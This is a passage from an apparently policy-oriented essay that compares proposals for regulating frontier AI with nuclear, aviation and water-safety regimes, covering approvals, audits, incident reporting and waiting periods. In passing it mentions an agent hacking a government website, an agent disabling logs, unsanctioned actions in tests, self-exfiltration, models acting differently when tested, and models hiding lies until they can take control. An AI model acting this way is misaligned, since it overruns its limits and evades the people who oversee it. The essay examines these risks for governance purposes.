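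*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that compliance costs are fixed, so large companies can afford them and startups cannot. For example, if compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while a startup with $50 million spends 40%.

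One reply is to exempt small companies. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The original FRONTIER Act also set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small company's model can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry particularly about models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Basing the exemption on what a model can do would make more sense than basing it on revenue, but the regulator would need tests good enough to tell which models qualify.

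Regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though everyone formally complied with the procedures. Requiring approval therefore achieves little unless the regulator is willing to withhold it.

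### A separate body that can revise the limits

WHO's guideline value for arsenic in drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre, down from 50 until 1993. WHO calls the present value provisional, partly because water suppliers in many places would struggle to get arsenic below that level. Governments can tell from the label that the value is a compromise with what is practical, and that WHO may change it.

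A standing body can publish a first limit even if none of the four conditions is met, but it needs new evidence to improve that limit. For arsenic, much of that evidence came from people who fell ill after drinking contaminated water for years. An AI regulator could learn from tests, incidents and research, but not from catastrophes that affect the whole population. It could set a provisional limit on training compute, or on how often agents break the rules of a standard test, and tighten it a year later without having claimed that the first limit was right.

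AI changes much faster than the evidence on arsenic does. The ICRP spent eight years discussing its current recommendations, whereas the length of tasks AI models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Anthropic also wants the criteria to move eventually from training compute to capabilities, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. Even with annual reviews, a threshold could be badly out of date for months.

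Legislation is even slower. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem. If METR's trend continued for those 18 months, the time horizon of the best models would double five times, from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the act passed, so the government would have that power before it had any standards for when to use it.

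A regulator that can change its rules quickly can also change them arbitrarily, and Anthropic wants procedural and judicial safeguards against that. One compromise is to let emergency changes expire unless someone confirms them, as MIRI's draft treaty does with its thirty-day limit.

The body also has to be separate from the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's proposals may still be good, but his motives are a reason for someone else to write the details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI plan for covering how federal law would override state law in far more detail than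 the measurement methods, the thresholds or the organisations that would assess models. The regime could not work without these, and policymakers would have to create most of them.

### Optimisation without a measure of risk

British nuclear operators must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Özcan explains that an operator writes a safety case, which lists the hazards and sets out why reducing the risks further would cost too much for the safety gained. Weighing cost against safety is easiest in radiation protection, because engineers can measure how much a thicker wall reduces the dose and multiply that by the number of people behind it.

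Of all these features, optimisation therefore depends most on physical measurement. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The fixes were probably useful, but nobody can say whether they halved the risk of catastrophe or barely changed it, so nobody can say whether fixing another 18,000 would be reasonable.

Assessors can get around this problem by calculating how much a safeguard would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million. At $9.5 million per death, roughly what the NRC's example implies for preventing a cancer, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a loss of about $78 quadrillion. The safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than about one in 800 million. An assessor only needs to know whether the reduction is likely to exceed that level,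 not its exact size.

The problem with applying an "as low as reasonable" rule to frontier AI is that it would justify almost any sensible precaution. A reactor operator eventually reaches a point where another wall is not worth the money, but a frontier developer would hardly ever reach that point. In practice, the rule would require the developer to spend as much as it could afford.

Delay has a different downside, which could provide a stopping point. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, so a six-week delay to a superintelligence that would have prevented them all would mean about 7 million more deaths. If we count only people alive now and treat every death equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points. This calculation overstates the deaths caused by one company's delay, because its competitors would carry on. Experts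 could still disagree about whether six weeks of safety work would lower the risk that much, but that is far easier to judge than the total risk.

Regulators can also compare a company's practices with good practice elsewhere, which is how British inspectors judge many ordinary hazards. If four developers lock their most sensitive models in restricted computing clusters and a fifth does not, the fifth should have to explain why. But a whole industry can be careless. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932 in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly had none. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court or regulator could apply the same reasoning to a cheap AI safeguard that no company had yet adopted.

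All these methods depend on knowing whether a measure raises or lowers the risk. Training a model to pass honesty tests might make it more honest or better at hiding lies, and comparing costs cannot settle which. Optimisation can therefore carry over to precautions that clearly lower risk, such as protecting a model from theft, but it is much less useful for the training methods that matter most to loss of control.

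### Reporting and investigation

Anyone who works in American aviation can report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment. Higgins explains that people might otherwise keep quiet about mistakes that nobody else saw. In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which looks for dangerous trends in these reports and in flight data. The group decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety, so the airlines share this data.

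Reporting depends on frequent, observable small failures, and AI has plenty of them. Laws now require companies to report some of these. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the kind of incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that European guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, including a model copying itself out of its developer's systems.

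These deadlines apply only to companies, and only to incidents serious enough to meet a legal definition. An engineer who notices that an agent has twice switched off a log may have seen something important that no definition covers. California protects whistleblowers, but an engineer should not have to accuse an employer to pass on an observation like that. Higgins suggests creating an AI counterpart to the aviation team, and a button that lets any user report unsafe answers to that team. Users would mostly report ordinary errors. A confidential channel for developers' staff would probably be more valuable, because their reports would be fewer and more relevant to catastrophe.

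Legal liability could discourage reporting. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and a company that expects to be sued has a reason to write down as little as possible. Aviation has partly solved this problem. American law keeps official accident investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue the airline using other evidence.

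Accident investigation needs observable harm and survivors to study it, so it cannot follow a catastrophe that kills everyone. But there is much to investigate in earlier incidents. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj mentions a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. Investigators could establish what instructions the agent had, which safeguards failed to stop it, how long it took anyone to notice and whether other models share the flaw.

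AI investigators have an advantage over plane crash investigators because they can run the same model in the same situation again. British testers found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts. If investigators added one safeguard, repeated the test and found only two, they would have good evidence that the safeguard worked in that situation. They could do this only if the developer had kept the exact version of the model and its records, and a law would have to require developers to keep them. The model might also behave differently if it detected that the rerun was a test.

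The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an air accident without the airline's consent. METR and Redwood Research have investigated AI incidents, but outside researchers like them usually depend on the access a company grants. Giving a public body the power to demand AI companies' records would be a modest change, and it could be made despite the missing conditions.

### Audits of companies and governments

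ICAO has audited governments since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has aviation laws, trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines, but they do not inspect aircraft. In 2015 ICAO published a warning about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and Thailand had to re-examine its airlines before ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The audits work largely because other countries can refuse to let an airline land.

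Auditing needs written standards and access, but it doesn't depend on any of the four conditions. An auditor doesn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to check that a developer tested a model before using it internally, kept records and fixed the problems. This makes auditing one of the easiest features to transfer, although a company could pass every check and still be dangerous if the standards were wrong.

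Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Because the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled the control standards, it is unclear what the auditors will check against.

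Companies could choose lenient auditors, just as they could choose lenient risk assessors. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's framework would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping". Amodei would also place evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, which Parekh compares to bank supervision. An evaluator who is there every day can see what a company does between inspections, but may also become friendly with the staff. The SAFE AI Act would use government employees for this job, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations.

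Bhardwaj suggests that AI companies could also learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities set up an institute whose teams, including staff from rival plants, inspect each member's reactors. The utilities knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. AI companies are similarly exposed to one another's accidents. But most nuclear utilities sold electricity in separate regions and lost little by helping each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. A government regulator also backed the nuclear institute, so the institute is better evidence for adding peer inspection to regulation than for relying on peer inspection alone.

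### Slow change and waiting periods

Aircraft manufacturers change their designs slowly, which keeps the old accident record relevant. An AI developer that did the same would have to give up most of the improvements that customers pay for, and it has no record of whole-population catastrophes to preserve. AI development is also speeding up. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, because AI does a growing share of the work.

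Amodei proposes a waiting period as a substitute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The November essay proposes a ban of perhaps 60 to 90 days on using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The ban is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor without human intervention. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

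A waiting period slows development most when progress is fastest. If a company takes 120 days to build each generation, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12%. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would more than double the cycle to 24 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it tenfold to 100 days. These figures assume that all progress stops during the wait. The company could continue its research with older models, so the actual slowdown would be smaller.

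The wait also gives people time to observe the new model in other work. If a company runs 10,000 agents and a dangerous behaviour appears on average once in a million agent-days, the company has a 13% chance of seeing it at least once in 14 days and a 59% chance in 90 days. Even the longer wait would not expose a model that behaves well until it has a chance to take control.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations led to a system that nobody could stop, six such waits would postpone the disaster by 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and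 because safe AI is possible. Häggström's arithmetic is a fair criticism of waiting as a complete solution. The criticism is weaker if people use the time to find faults and can extend the wait when they do. Amodei wants an agency to have the power to extend it substantially.

Waiting periods do not limit how much the next model may differ from the last. The SAFE AI Act comes closer, because it would let CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, require companies to keep capability growth or development inputs within set limits. A company might have to show, for example, that a new model's time horizon was no more than twice the last one's. Limiting growth would give more warning time, but it would not make earlier models a reliable guide to later ones. Two models with similar scores can work very differently, and a model that scores only slightly higher than the last might be the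 first that can deceive every tester.

### What one country can do alone

A single government can license the models that companies train or sell on its territory, set up a standing regulator, require optimisation, collect reports, investigate incidents and order audits. California, New York and Illinois have adopted some of these measures without waiting for Congress. But acting alone gives limited protection, because a catastrophe that affects the whole population could begin in any country. If developers in five countries each contributed an equal share of the risk, a country that halved its share would reduce the total by only 10%.

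Nuclear power has little binding international safety regulation. Özcan points out that many IAEA standards are not legally binding and leave the choice of risk thresholds to national authorities. The agency's compulsory inspections mainly check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it generally reviews reactor safety only when a country invites it to. Countries agreed to notify one another of accidents that could cross borders only in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl.

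The AI equivalent may come before a disaster. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China. Countries can agree on a hotline fairly easily because neither side gives up any capability. VandeHei and Allen report that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Governments could sign such a pact without agreeing on what any company must do.

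Waiting periods depend much more on agreement between countries. A country could start one alone, but if it led its rivals by six months and each 90-day wait stopped its progress completely, two waits would use up the lead. Compliance with an agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but to check that a company is not using its newest model for research, they would have to see what its staff and AI agents do every day. Few governments would give foreign inspectors such access to their leading companies.

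Auditing governments, as ICAO does, would require less access, because foreign auditors could check that each country's regulator has legal powers, competent staff and access to the companies without seeing the AI models themselves. Enforcement would need a substitute for the threat to refuse an airline's flights. Countries could withhold advanced chips or access to their markets, but a country that makes its own chips and has a large home market might not care. An unsafe airline also has to fly to another country to endanger most people there, whereas a dangerous AI system could reach them over the internet.

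The table gives the result for each feature where the harm to prevent is a whole-population catastrophe.

| Feature | Condition it relies on | Result for AI | Can one country adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before operation | Physical measurement, accident record | Carries over if changed: earlier approval, based on arguments and tests | Yes |
| Standing body that revises limits | Observable harm, for better revisions | Carries over | Yes |
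| Optimisation | Physical measurement | Carries over if changed: good practice and break-even estimates | Yes |
| Confidential reporting | Frequent, observable small failures | Carries over | Yes, though sharing reports abroad needs agreement |
| Independent investigation | Observable harm | Carries over if changed: smaller incidents only | Yes, for incidents within its reach |
| Outside audit of companies | None | Carries over | Yes |
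| Outside audit of governments | None | Carries over if changed: a new means of enforcement | No |
| Slow, incremental design | Accident record | Fails: waiting periods provide time but no record | Yes, but waiting periods need agreement to last |
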